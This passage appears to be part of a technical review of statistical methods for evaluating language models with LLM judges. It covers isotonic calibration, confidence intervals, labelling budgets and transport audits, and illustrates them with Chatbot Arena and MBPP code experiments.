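Scoring more answers reduces only the first source of variance. With 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, Landesberg and Narayan attribute about 90% of the total variance to the map. An interval that treats the map as exact would be less than a third as wide as it should be, since the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32.

In tests with 250 to 2,500 prompts and labels on 5% or 25% of them, intervals of this kind had coverage of only 15% to 52%, against a target of 95%. A jackknife, which refitted the map with one fold left out at a time and used the spread of the results to estimate the missing variance, raised coverage to between 70% and 89%. Coverage was still too low because the jackknife accounted for the map's variance but did not remove the bias in the estimate.

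Their preferred method combines a bootstrap with the out-of-fold residual correction. The bootstrap draws a new sample from the original prompts, with some prompts appearing several times and others not at all, then refits the map and recalculates the estimate. The spread of the estimates after 2,000 repetitions gives the interval. Coverage was between 93% and 99%, again excluding the unhelpful model, on which transport fails.

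Misclassification correction needs the same allowance. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend includes the sampling error in the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as in the pass rate. An interval based on the pass rate alone would narrow towards zero width as the judge scored more answers, even if the sensitivity and specificity were estimated from only a few labels.

### The Arena benchmark

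Landesberg and Narayan drew 5,000 English opening prompts at random from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 for which they had complete data on all five models. Because GPT-5 had labelled every answer, they could hide most of the labels, estimate each model's average from the rest and compare the result with the average of all the labels. They tried 13 estimators with five sample sizes (500 to 5,000 prompts) and five settings for the share of labels kept (5% to 100%), and repeated each combination 50 times.

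The table compares raw scores with the two versions of isotonic calibration, averaged over these settings. The first two rows leave out the unhelpful model, and the last two include all five.

| | Raw scores | Calibrated on score | Calibrated on score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a model's level | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 0% | about 95% | about 95% |
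| Pairs of models in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Best model correctly identified | 79.6% | 84.1% | 89.5% |

Calibration improved estimates of levels far more than rankings. It cut the typical error in a level by about 70% and turned useless intervals into accurate ones. The share of correctly ordered model pairs rose by only 3.5 percentage points, mostly from adding answer length as an input. Applying the same rising curve to every model's scores mostly leaves the models in the same order. Adding length can change the order because the calibration can then lower the predictions for a model that writes long answers without lowering them for the others.

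If every method placed the unhelpful model last, raw scores correctly ordered the six pairs that exclude it about 85% of the time, and the best calibrated version did so about 91% of the time. One of those six pairs is the baseline and its copy with a different random seed. Their true averages should be almost the same, so misordering them would hardly matter in practice.

Landesberg and Narayan also report a ranking accuracy of 99% with 5,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them. The benchmark has only 4,961 prompts, so each run must use nearly all of them. The 50 repetitions therefore share the same prompts and answers but differ in which answers have labels. The 99% result shows that 250 labels were enough to recover the order of these five models on these prompts. They call the 94% average more representative.

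The benchmark also tested whether a team could avoid generating new answers. The usual approach reuses the baseline's old answers, giving more weight to those the new model would likely have written. Even after calibration and a procedure to stabilise the weights, this method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. For the three targets other than the reseeded baseline, only 19% to 49% of the baseline's answers were typical of what the target would write, so there were few relevant answers to reweight. Errors in the probabilities used to calculate the weights added to the problem. Combining old and new answers ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, no better than using the new answers alone.

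### Calibration against misclassification correction

In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared isotonic calibration with Lee and colleagues' misclassification correction on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers with recorded preferences. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the targets were verbose, terse and contrarian versions of the system. Both methods had the same number of labels. Misclassification correction needs a yes-or-no verdict, so Landesberg and Narayan tried five cut-offs for the judge's score and kept the best.

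| Method | Typical error | Coverage | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic calibration | 0.004 | 96.4% | 0.015 |
| Misclassification correction, best cut-off | 0.061 | 98.9% | 0.136 |

Both sets of intervals were reliable, but those from isotonic calibration were about a ninth as wide. An interval of 27 points is of little use to a team choosing between two similar models. The judge's average J was about 0.41, so misclassification correction multiplies sampling errors by about 2.4. On code, J was only 0.05, and the same errors would grow twentyfold. The cut-off also discards information, since it treats an answer just above it the same as one the judge strongly prefers.

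Landesberg and Narayan developed one of the two methods, but Chen and colleagues' proof independently supports the direction of the result. The size of the advantage depends on the experiment, in which the labelled and test sets had about the same share of preferred answers. This favours a fitted map, and misclassification correction did better when Landesberg and Narayan made the shares differ.

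### Very small labelled samples

Many teams have a few dozen labels rather than a few hundred. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested corrections at this scale and built the recommendations into evalstats, a free software package. He advises at least 30 human labels for each system being compared. With fewer than 15, the software reports no corrected results.

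Arawjo gives a formula for how much a judge adds to a small sample. It converts the labels a team has into the number of labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / scored answers))

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. With 30 labels, 1,000 scored answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is about 49. In his simulations, gains became worthwhile at about this ρ², where the labels counted for roughly 1.5 times their number. Below a ρ² of 0.2, he recommends dropping the judge and analysing the labels alone. This rule would exclude Li's verbosity judge, whose ρ² is about 0.05.

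Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similar gain on real data when estimating the percentage of relevant products among the top four results of a shopping search. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, reduced it to 3.50. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reaching 3.50 without the judge would have taken about 48 labelled queries instead of 30.

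Correcting a judge's bias can matter more than the gain in precision. In Arawjo's synthetic example, a developer adds style rules to a feedback tool and tests them on 60 practice interviews. The new version is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but it also writes shorter text, and the judge rewards length. The difference in raw judge scores is −0.08 points, which looks like a tie. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected difference is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The example shows that a small sample of labels can reveal a large bias, but because the data are synthetic, it doesn't show how often this happens.

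Arawjo's simulations suggest that using a judge's scores directly can be a serious mistake even when they agree closely with human ratings. The judge in that example had an agreement score of 0.83, which many researchers would accept as a reason to use its scores this way. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference between two equal systems was highest when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error produces narrow intervals, so even a small bias towards one system looks like a real difference. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement did lower the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% in one case with a kappa of 0.81.

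Small samples also make it easier to underestimate the judge's error. If a judge happens to agree with all 30 labels, PPI treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements, one in each direction, which leaves the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval. A team can also cause an underestimate by adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled answers. The judge then makes fewer mistakes on those answers than on the rest, so the correction is too small. The answers used to adjust the judge should therefore be different from those used to correct its scores.

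Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items because most of them were too narrow in his simulations. On paired yes-or-no data, no version reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Landesberg and Narayan's bootstrap had 93% coverage with about 12 labels and 250 scored answers, which is hard to reconcile with Arawjo's results. However, their bootstrap refits the map and corrects its bias, while Arawjo's warning concerns intervals for ordinary averages and differences. They also tested it on one set of prompts with labels on a fine scale, so a team with 20 yes-or-no labels can't assume that its bootstrap intervals will be as reliable.

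Another option when labels are few is to accept a little bias in return for a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a plausible range. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 labelled failures, for example, the default range for its detection rate would be about 0.67 to 0.87. The method then finds the failure rate and error rates within these limits that best explain both the labels and the much larger set of judge verdicts.

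In tests, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The estimate will be biased if the true error rates lie outside the range.

### How to spend a labelling budget

Landesberg and Narayan's headline saving is 14-fold, from $55.00 to $4.05, but it depends on sharing the same 250 labels among five models. For one model, 5,000 labels cost $11.00, while 250 labels and 5,000 judge scores cost $1.25, an 8.8-fold saving. The saving is also 8.8-fold for five models if each needs its own 250 labels. The 14-fold figure therefore assumes that one model's calibration map works for the other four.

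It also leaves out the cost of checking that assumption. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 audit labels for each target model. At their prices, four audits of 50 labels each would reduce the saving to about 12 times, and four of 200 would reduce it to about 9.5 times. The 10 to 20 percent in extra costs that they estimate would pay for roughly 45 to 90 labels per target, in the lower half of their recommended range.

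The comparison with labelling every answer may also overstate the saving, because a team that wants one model's average might need only a few hundred labels. With 250 labels, 5,000 scored answers and a ρ² of 0.4, Arawjo's formula gives about 400 effective labels. At GPT-5 prices, buying 400 labels costs $0.88, less than the $1.25 for 250 labels and the judge. If a human label costs a dollar, the same judge saves about $150. A cheap judge is most useful when labels are expensive or when the same labels can be used for several models.

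Divekar found that the gains in precision from adding judge scores levelled off at about 100 scored items per label. With 30 labelled queries, 3,000 scored queries gave almost the same precision as 60,000. Scoring all 60,000 with Claude 3 Sonnet cost $946, so scoring only the first 3,000 would have cost about $47. The gains level off because the term 1 − labels / scored answers in the formula is already 0.99 with 3,000 queries and cannot rise above 1.

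Under Landesberg and Narayan's budget rule, the ratio of spending on labels to spending on scores should equal the ratio of the map's variance to the variance from the prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, the map contributes about nine times as much variance as the prompts, but the team spends $0.11 on labels and $0.14 on scores, so it should clearly buy more labels. If the map's variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the best share of answers to label at these prices is about 17% rather than 5%.

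The right share of prompts to label depends on the judge and the task, and a team can't know it before collecting some labels. For a new kind of task, Landesberg and Narayan suggest starting with a larger batch, such as 2,000 prompts with labels on a quarter of them. The team can then use this batch to estimate the smallest difference between models that it could detect with different numbers of prompts and labels, and choose the cheapest combination that is precise enough for later comparisons.

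## The audit test on a new model

A transport audit labels a small random sample of a new model's answers, averages their residuals, and tests whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

### What the mean residual measures

Let E stand for the average over all the answers that the target model gives to the prompts of interest. Rearranging the earlier formula for a level gives

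true level − calibrated estimate = E[Y] − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)] = mean residual

A mean residual of −0.04 means that the calibrated estimate is 0.04 too high. Landesberg and Narayan use the identity to turn the vague question of whether the judge still works on this model into a hypothesis about one average, which they can test with a sample of labels.

When one map converts the scores of two models, the same identity gives the error in their estimated difference as the first model's mean residual minus the second's. The baseline's mean residual is close to zero, so the error in the target's estimated difference from the baseline is about equal to the target's mean residual.

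A mean residual can differ from zero for two reasons. Write b(S) for the average label of the baseline's answers at a given score, and t(S) for the average label of the target's answers at that score. Then

mean residual = E[t(S) − b(S)] + E[b(S) − f(S)]

The mean residual on the new model is the sum of the transport gap and the fitting error. The transport gap arises when the same judge score corresponds to different average labels on the baseline and the new model. Fitting error arises when the fitted map doesn't follow the baseline's true curve, usually because the team had few labels. Suppose that at the new model's scores, the baseline's true curve averages 0.60, the fitted map averages 0.61, and the new model's labels average 0.57. The mean residual is −0.04 (0.57 − 0.61), of which −0.03 (0.57 − 0.60) is transport gap and −0.01 (0.60 − 0.61) is fitting error. More baseline labels would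 reduce the fitting error but not the transport gap. A team that fitted its map on 50 labels should therefore consider a poor fit before concluding that the judge treats the new model differently.

### Why transport requires less than Prentice's criterion

If Prentice's criterion holds and the map follows the baseline's curve, the mean residual is zero at each score and therefore zero overall, so the criterion implies transport. The reverse is false, as in this invented example:

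| Judge score | Share of the target's answers | Predicted label | Average label | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| High | 50% | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| All answers | 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The map is wrong at both scores, but the errors cancel, so the estimated level of 0.65 is right. Transport therefore holds even though Prentice's criterion fails. Transport is the weaker condition, and testing it takes far fewer labels because it concerns a single average to which every labelled answer contributes. Testing Prentice's criterion would require enough labels to compare the two models at every score.

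The cancellation depends on the mix of answers. If the team moves the same model to a product where 80% of its answers get the high score, the predicted level becomes 0.74 and the true level 0.704, so the estimate is 0.036 too high. A pass therefore applies only to prompts like those in the audit sample.

The mean residual can also be zero when the spread of the labels differs between the baseline and the target. At a given score, the baseline's answers might all be mediocre while the target's are either excellent or dreadful, with the same average. The estimate of the target's average label would be right, but an estimate of how often it gives a dreadful answer could be badly wrong. Landesberg and Narayan note that the same limitation applies to subgroups and the extremes of the score range.

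### The steps of an audit

1. Freeze the map, along with the judge, its prompt and its scoring scale.
2. Draw a random sample of the target model's answers to the prompts that the estimate should cover.
3. Have the same reference labeller label them under the same instructions.
4. Subtract the map's prediction from each label and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for that average.
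6. Adjust the threshold for the number of models under test, then decide.

Freezing the map matters because isotonic regression preserves the mean of the labels it is fitted to. If the team refitted the map on the audit labels alone, the mean residual on those labels would be exactly zero and every model would pass. Refitting on the baseline and audit labels together has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose the map only subtracts a constant, which the team estimated from 250 baseline labels, and 100 audit labels have a mean residual of −0.04. If the team refits the constant on all 350 labels, the constant moves by 100/350 of that residual. The mean residual on the audit labels then shrinks to about −0.029, although the model has not changed.

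Random sampling matters as much. Users who choose to rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, and an audit based on their ratings could fail a model even though the map is right for it. The documentation of *CJE*, the software package that implements the method, warns that hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse a comparison without any visible sign of a problem. A team can still label some kinds of answers more often than others if it knows the rates. If it labels half of the low-scoring answers and a tenth of the high-scoring ones, it weights each labelled low-scoring answer by 2 and each labelled high-scoring answer by 10 when averaging.

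The software can't detect a biased sample or a change in the judge, so the team has to ensure that the sample is unbiased and the judge stays the same. If the provider updates the judge between calibration and audit, both the judge and the model being evaluated will have changed, and the team can't tell from a failed audit which change caused the failure.

The simplest calculation for the interval divides the standard deviation of the residuals by the square root of the number of labels. This assumes that the residuals are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to have similar errors. If the sample includes several answers per prompt, the team should treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

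### An example with 100 labels

Suppose a team labels 100 of a new model's answers, and the residuals have a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2 / √100 = 0.02, so the mean is two standard errors below zero. The p-value is the probability of a mean at least this far from zero if the true mean residual were zero. The one-sample t-test that Landesberg and Narayan specify gives a p-value of about 0.048, so the model fails the audit at the usual 5% level.

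Suppose the team audits four models. If the map were right for all of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% for each model.

| | One model audited | Four models audited |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the p-value | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
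| Matching confidence interval | −0.079 to −0.001 | −0.090 to +0.010 |
| Smallest mean residual that fails | about 0.039 | about 0.050 |
| Verdict on a mean residual of −0.04 | fail | pass |

The same model with the same labels now passes because the team tested three others alongside it. With 20 models, the threshold would fall to 0.25%, and a model would fail only if its mean residual exceeded about 0.060.

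Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder for an audit to find fault with the map and easier for a team to go on using it, because a significant result in an audit is evidence against the map. In a drug trial, a significant result is evidence that the drug works, so the same correction guards against the more tempting mistake of claiming an effect that isn't there. A team that worries more about publishing a wrong level than about an unnecessary investigation can keep the 5% threshold for each model and accept more false alarms.

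Landesberg and Narayan also allow the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures. With four models, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05 in turn. The model with the largest p-value at or below its threshold fails, as does every model with a smaller p-value. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.020, 0.046 and 0.600, the first two models fail, whereas Bonferroni would fail only the first.

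The calculation so far treats the map as exact. To allow for its uncertainty, Landesberg and Narayan apply the jackknife to the audit residuals. Suppose five refits of the map, each leaving out one fold, give mean residuals of −0.030, −0.035, −0.040, −0.045 and −0.050 on the same 100 answers. The squared deviations from their average sum to 0.00025, and the jackknife multiplies this sum by 4/5 to get a variance of 0.0002. Adding the sampling variance of 0.02² = 0.0004 gives a total variance of 0.0006 and a standard error of about 0.024. The p-value rises to about 0.11, so the model would pass even at the 5% level.

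The appropriate interval depends on what the team wants to know. If it plans to use this particular frozen map, the mean residual on the target is the map's error there, whatever the cause, and the narrower interval shows how precisely the audit has measured it. The wider interval is for testing whether the relationship between scores and labels differs between the two models. It allows for the possibility that a map fitted on other labels might have had a different error. A team that reports only the wider interval could therefore pass a map that is probably wrong, because the error might have come from the fitting.

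If the calibration map passes the audit, the team reuses it for that model; otherwise, the team collects labels to recalibrate or drops its claim about the model's score level. The result applies only to the model, prompt population and period audited, so a new group of users or a later month needs its own audit, which counts as another test.

### The audit on Chatbot Arena answers

In the main experiment, Landesberg and Narayan audited four target models at the 1.25% significance level, with labels on 25% of the answers. The judge and GPT-5 had the same instructions to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness.

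| Target model | Difference from the baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | same model and system prompt, different random seed | pass |
| New prompt | system prompt asking the model to imagine several replies and choose the one that would most improve the user's life | pass |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1 405B instead of Llama 3.3 70B | pass |
| Unhelpful | system prompt telling the model to confuse and mislead the user | fail, mean residual −0.31, p < 0.001 |

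Landesberg and Narayan describe the residuals of the three passing models as centered at zero but do not give their intervals in the text. All three models are closely related to the baseline, and the copy should pass almost by definition. None of them tests a switch to another developer's model, which would probably change the style of the answers more.

The failure was easy to detect. The unhelpful model also fails the audit in an example that comes with *CJE* and uses only 50 held-out labels for each target model. A residual of −0.31 is about eight times as large as the one in the 100-label example, so the experiment shows that the audit can detect a large error, but not how well it detects errors of 0.03 or 0.05.

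Landesberg and Narayan's explanation of how this failure affects the ranking has an arithmetic problem. They say the unhelpful model still ranks last because its corrected value, about 0.48, is well below the other models' roughly 0.75. But if 0.48 is the value after subtracting 0.31, the calibrated estimate was 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful model first before the correction. If 0.48 is instead the calibrated estimate before correction, the true level is about 0.17, and the model ranks last with or without the correction. The second reading fits better with the rest of the benchmark, where calibrated scores identified the best model in most runs.

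### The audit on code

The second experiment replaced GPT-5's labels with unit test results, which are more objective. Landesberg and Narayan tested solutions to 257 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks. Y is 1 if a solution passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated the probability that each solution would pass. The baseline was GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, with a standard prompt. The map used only the judge's score.

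| Model | True pass rate | Mean residual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt (baseline) | 87.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | not significant | pass |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | not significant | pass |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 (p = 0.006) | fail |
| Unhelpful, with deliberate bugs | 56.0% | −0.280 (p < 0.001) | fail |

The result for GPT-4o mini is more interesting than the one for the unhelpful model, which was designed to fail, because GPT-4o mini is an ordinary, cheaper model that a team might consider using. Its p-value of 0.006 is below the 0.0125 threshold for four models. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.024, so the 95% interval for the mean residual runs from roughly −0.11 to −0.02.

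Landesberg and Narayan attribute this failure to self-preference, since GPT-4o mini was judging its own code. The pass rates suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the judge's scores carried no information. The calibration map would then be flat, and every model's estimate would equal the baseline's pass rate. GPT-4o mini's true pass rate is 6.5 points below the baseline's and its mean residual is also −6.5 points, so its calibrated estimate was 87.4%, the same as the baseline's pass rate.

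Other evidence supports this. The judge's average Youden's J on code was 0.05, where 0 is chance. For the unhelpful model, the mean residual of −0.280 implies a calibrated estimate of 84.0%. That estimate is only 3.4 points below the baseline, while the true pass rate fell by 31.4 points. The calibration map therefore missed nearly 90% of the decline, even though there was no reason to expect the judge to favour this model.

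Self-preference may still have contributed, but this experiment can't separate it from the judge's weakness. One test would be to have GPT-4o mini score another model with a pass rate of about 81%. If the mean residual were also about −0.065, the judge's weakness would explain the failure. If it were much closer to zero, self-preference would be the better explanation, and only then would replacing the judge with an unrelated model of the same quality help.

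Because the judge is weak, the two passed audits also don't show that its scores helped. GPT-4o with the expert or minimal prompt passed almost exactly as many tests as the baseline did, so a calibration map that ignored the judge would have passed both audits. The calibrated estimates for these two models have about the errors one would expect from copying the baseline's pass rate. The last column below gives the standard error of an 87.4% pass rate estimated from the same number of independent labels.

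| Labels used for calibration | Typical error, raw scores | Typical error, calibrated | Standard error of the baseline's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| 97 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 244 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 487 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 974 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Landesberg and Narayan report that error fell by 18% with 49 labels and by 84% with 974, and they present this as evidence that calibration carries over to code. The reduction does show that calibration removed the judge's constant error. But the match between the last two columns suggests that the improvement came almost entirely from the labels rather than the judge's scores. The audit could reveal this only when the target model's quality differed from the baseline's.

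### Scores outside the labelled range

A related check needs no new reference labels, so a team can run it before paying for an audit. It measures the share of the target model's scores that fall outside the range of scores on the labelled answers. An isotonic map is flat outside that range.

Landesberg and Narayan's 5% limit on this share also limits the error it can cause in the average. When labels run from 0 to 1, the map's error on a single answer can't exceed 1, so 5% of the answers can't shift the average by more than 0.05. The limit doesn't cover errors inside the range, and it is fairly loose, since 0.05 is larger in size than the mean residual of −0.04 in the example above.

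Suppose the map ends at a score of 0.90, where it predicts a label of 0.70, and 8% of a new model's answers score higher and are also assigned 0.70. If the labels for those answers average 0.50, the estimated level is 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016 too high. If their labels are all 0, it is 0.056 too high. The team can't tell from the judge's scores which case applies, so it should label some of those answers.

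The paper's software withholds the level only if the share exceeds the limit and the map is nearly flat over the lowest or highest tenth of the labelled scores. The second condition is debatable, because a map that is still rising steeply at its edge gives more reason to expect the labels to keep rising beyond it, which would make a flat extension wrong. A cautious team would treat a share above 5% as a warning regardless of the slope.

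A model can also pass the range check while most of its answers lie where labels are scarce. In the code experiment, 31% of the unhelpful model's scores fell below the baseline's 10th percentile, where only about five of the 49 calibration labels would lie. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the model's failure to this sparse coverage. One very low labelled score would bring all these answers inside the range, but a single label can't establish how good such answers are on average.

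### Errors that cancel

The overall mean residual can't reveal the errors of +0.06 and −0.06 in the earlier example. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stronger check, which sorts the audited answers by judge score, divides them into ten equal groups (deciles), and examines the mean residual in each. A run of positive residuals at low scores and negative ones at high scores would show that the map is too steep for the new model.

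Testing ten groups requires far more labels than the basic audit. With 100 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, each decile has 10 labels and a standard error of about 0.063. After a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, a decile's mean residual would have to be at least 0.18 from zero to fail. Two groups are more realistic for a small audit. If 200 labels are split at the middle score, each half has a standard error of 0.02, so a mean residual of 0.06 is three standard errors from zero and fails even after correction. With 100 labels, the same residual is 2.1 standard errors from zero and passes the corrected test.

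Sorting by score doesn't reveal errors that cancel among answers with the same score. If a judge overrates padded answers and underrates plain ones by the same amount, and each decile contains equal numbers of the two, every decile will look fine. A team that suspects padding can sort the audited answers by length instead. Where fairness is a concern, Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate audits for the relevant groups of users. Each extra group adds a test and leaves fewer labels per test, so the team should choose the groups before looking at the residuals.

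Repeating the audit on fresh answers can detect changes over time. If the mean residual moves further from zero each month while the target model stays the same, the judge, the reference labeller or the prompts have probably changed.

### Verdicts in the current software

An early release of the package had two audit verdicts, described as PASS (the calibration was still valid) and FAIL (something had changed). Its example had 48 labels and a mean residual of +0.007, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. That interval includes zero, but also errors of five points in either direction, so the audit had not established that the calibration was still valid.

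Versions from 0.11.0 onward have five outcomes: PASS, FAIL, INCONCLUSIVE, NOT_GRADED and NOT_CHECKED. The introduction to *CJE* defines NOT_CHECKED as the state of a reused map that has no held-out labels from the new model yet. *CJE* leaves the exact rules for the other four to its technical documentation. PASS and FAIL are the verdicts of a held-out audit, and with INCONCLUSIVE available, an audit can find no error without counting as a pass. NOT_CHECKED already covers a model without audit labels, so NOT_GRADED presumably covers audits that have some labels but receive no verdict. Neither NOT_CHECKED nor NOT_GRADED is evidence that the map transports.

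NOT_CHECKED is also the default, because the audit is optional. The software still produces an estimate for an unaudited model, but prints "borrowed calibration" beside it. An example in the software's introduction illustrates the reason for this warning, using synthetic data for a production system and a candidate replacement. Both systems answered the same 20 prompts, and a judge scored all 40 answers. Human raters labelled ten of the production system's answers and none of the candidate's.

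| | Human labels | Estimated level | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 10 | 0.786 | 0.696 to 0.876 |
| Candidate (borrowed calibration) | 0 | 0.824 | 0.766 to 0.882 |
| Candidate minus production | – | +0.038 | −0.027 to +0.102 |

The candidate has no labels, yet its interval is about a third narrower than the production system's because it leaves out a source of error. The interval accounts for the choice of prompts and the uncertainty of a map fitted on ten labels, but not for the possibility that the map is wrong for the candidate. No calculation from these data could account for that possibility, because nobody has observed any residuals on the candidate's answers.

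The interval for the difference has the same gap. The software therefore also calculates the calibration error that would erase the candidate's lead, here a mean residual of −0.038. A mean residual of −0.065, the value for GPT-4o mini in the code experiment, would put the candidate 0.027 behind. Even if the interval had excluded zero, the software would not have reported a winner as ready for a decision.

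This is more cautious than version 0.2.25, which, according to its package description, learns the map from labelled samples and "applies it everywhere". The current version offers two ways to resolve a borrowed calibration. The team can label at least 20 random answers from the candidate and include them in the estimate, which then no longer relies entirely on the production system's labels. Or it can keep a random sample of labels out of the fitting and use them for an audit. The same labels can't do both, because fitting the map to them pulls their residuals towards zero. The package recommends labelling some answers from each model when there are only a few to compare. An audit becomes more attractive when a team wants to reuse one map for many models.

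## Why a pass says less than a fail

A failed audit is good evidence that the calibration map is wrong for the new model, because a correct map rarely produces a mean residual large enough to fail. A pass is weaker evidence that the map is right. The sample may have been too small to reveal an error, or the map may score some answers too high and others too low by amounts that cancel.

### How many labels an audit needs

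The power of a test is the probability that it detects an error of a given size. An audit at the 5% level fails a model when the sample's mean residual is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mean residual is d, about 80% of samples will have a mean above d minus 0.84 standard errors. The audit therefore has 80% power when d is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the number of labels gives

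labels needed = 7.84 × variance of the residuals / d²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. With a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an error of 0.05 takes 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0025, or about 125 labels. With 50 labels, the smallest error that the audit detects 80% of the time is about 0.08. Halving the error to be detected quadruples the number of labels.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 audit labels for each model. The table shows the chance that an audit of that size fails a model, again with a standard deviation of 0.2.

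| True mean residual | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 17% | 29% |
| 0.03 | 19% | 32% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 71% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

An audit in this range will catch a badly wrong map but often miss errors of two or three points. Landesberg and Narayan plan sample sizes for model comparisons around a target difference of 0.02. A calibration error of that size could create or hide such a difference, and detecting the error 80% of the time would take 784 labels. Auditing four models with a Bonferroni correction raises every label requirement by about 42%, so detecting an error of 0.05 takes 178 labels per model instead of 125.

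The three passes in the Arena experiment are probably stronger evidence than a team would get from following this advice. If the researchers labelled a quarter of all 4,961 answers, each audit had about 1,240 labels. Assuming the same standard deviation, an audit of that size would detect an error of about 0.019, even at the stricter threshold for four models.

The number of labels an audit needs also depends on the judge. If a straight line converts scores to labels, the variance of the residuals is the variance of the labels multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between score and label. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting an error of 0.05 takes about 67 labels with the correlation Li found for helpfulness (0.81) and about 186 with the correlation for verbosity (0.23). A weak judge's map barely responds to changes in quality, so the judge is more likely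 to need an audit, and the audit takes more labels.

Pass/fail labels also vary more than graded ones. In the code experiment, 87.4% of the baseline's solutions passed their tests, so the labels have a standard deviation of 0.33. If the judge explains almost none of that variation, detecting an error of 0.05 takes about 345 labels.

Low power makes a pass less informative than a fail. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that the true mean residual is 0 or −0.05, and audits the model with 50 labels. A correct map fails 5% of the time and a wrong one 42% of the time. After a fail, the probability that the map is wrong rises from 50% to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.05), or 89%. After a pass, the probability that it is right rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.58), or 62%. With 200 labels, these probabilities are 95% and 94%, so a pass is almost as informative as a fail for an error of this size.

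### Requiring evidence that the map is right

The audit passes the map unless there is enough evidence that it is wrong, so a team that buys fewer labels is more likely to get a pass even if the map is wrong. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the map is close enough to right before it can pass. Drug regulators similarly require makers of generic medicines to show that a copy behaves like the original.

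The team first chooses a margin, the largest calibration error it could tolerate. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for its mean residual lies inside the margin. Teams usually use a 90% interval because the procedure is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one showing that the error is below the upper limit and the other that it is above the lower limit.

Here are four invented audits with a residual standard deviation of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05:

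| Labels | Mean residual | 90% interval | Ordinary audit at 5% | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.05 | −0.097 to −0.003 | pass | not established |
| 200 | +0.01 | −0.013 to +0.033 | pass | pass |
| 1,000 | −0.02 | −0.030 to −0.010 | fail | pass |
| 100 | −0.12 | −0.153 to −0.087 | fail | error exceeds the margin |

The first model passes the ordinary audit even though the best estimate of its error is five points. The third fails because 1,000 labels are enough to show that its error isn't zero, though that error is small enough to ignore by the team's standard. A fail in an ordinary audit therefore shows that an error exists, and the interval shows whether it is large enough to matter.

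The early software example from Landesberg and Narayan would not pass this test at a margin of 0.05, although it got a PASS with 48 labels, a mean residual of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The example doesn't include the confidence level. If it was 95%, the 90% interval would run from about −0.04 to +0.053, and its upper end would still be above 0.05.

An equivalence test with few labels rarely passes any map. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05, a perfect map would pass only about 10% of the time with 50 labels. With fewer than 44 labels it could not pass, because the interval would extend beyond the margin even if the sample mean were exactly zero. A perfect map needs about 137 labels to pass 80% of the time, and a map with a small, tolerable error needs more.

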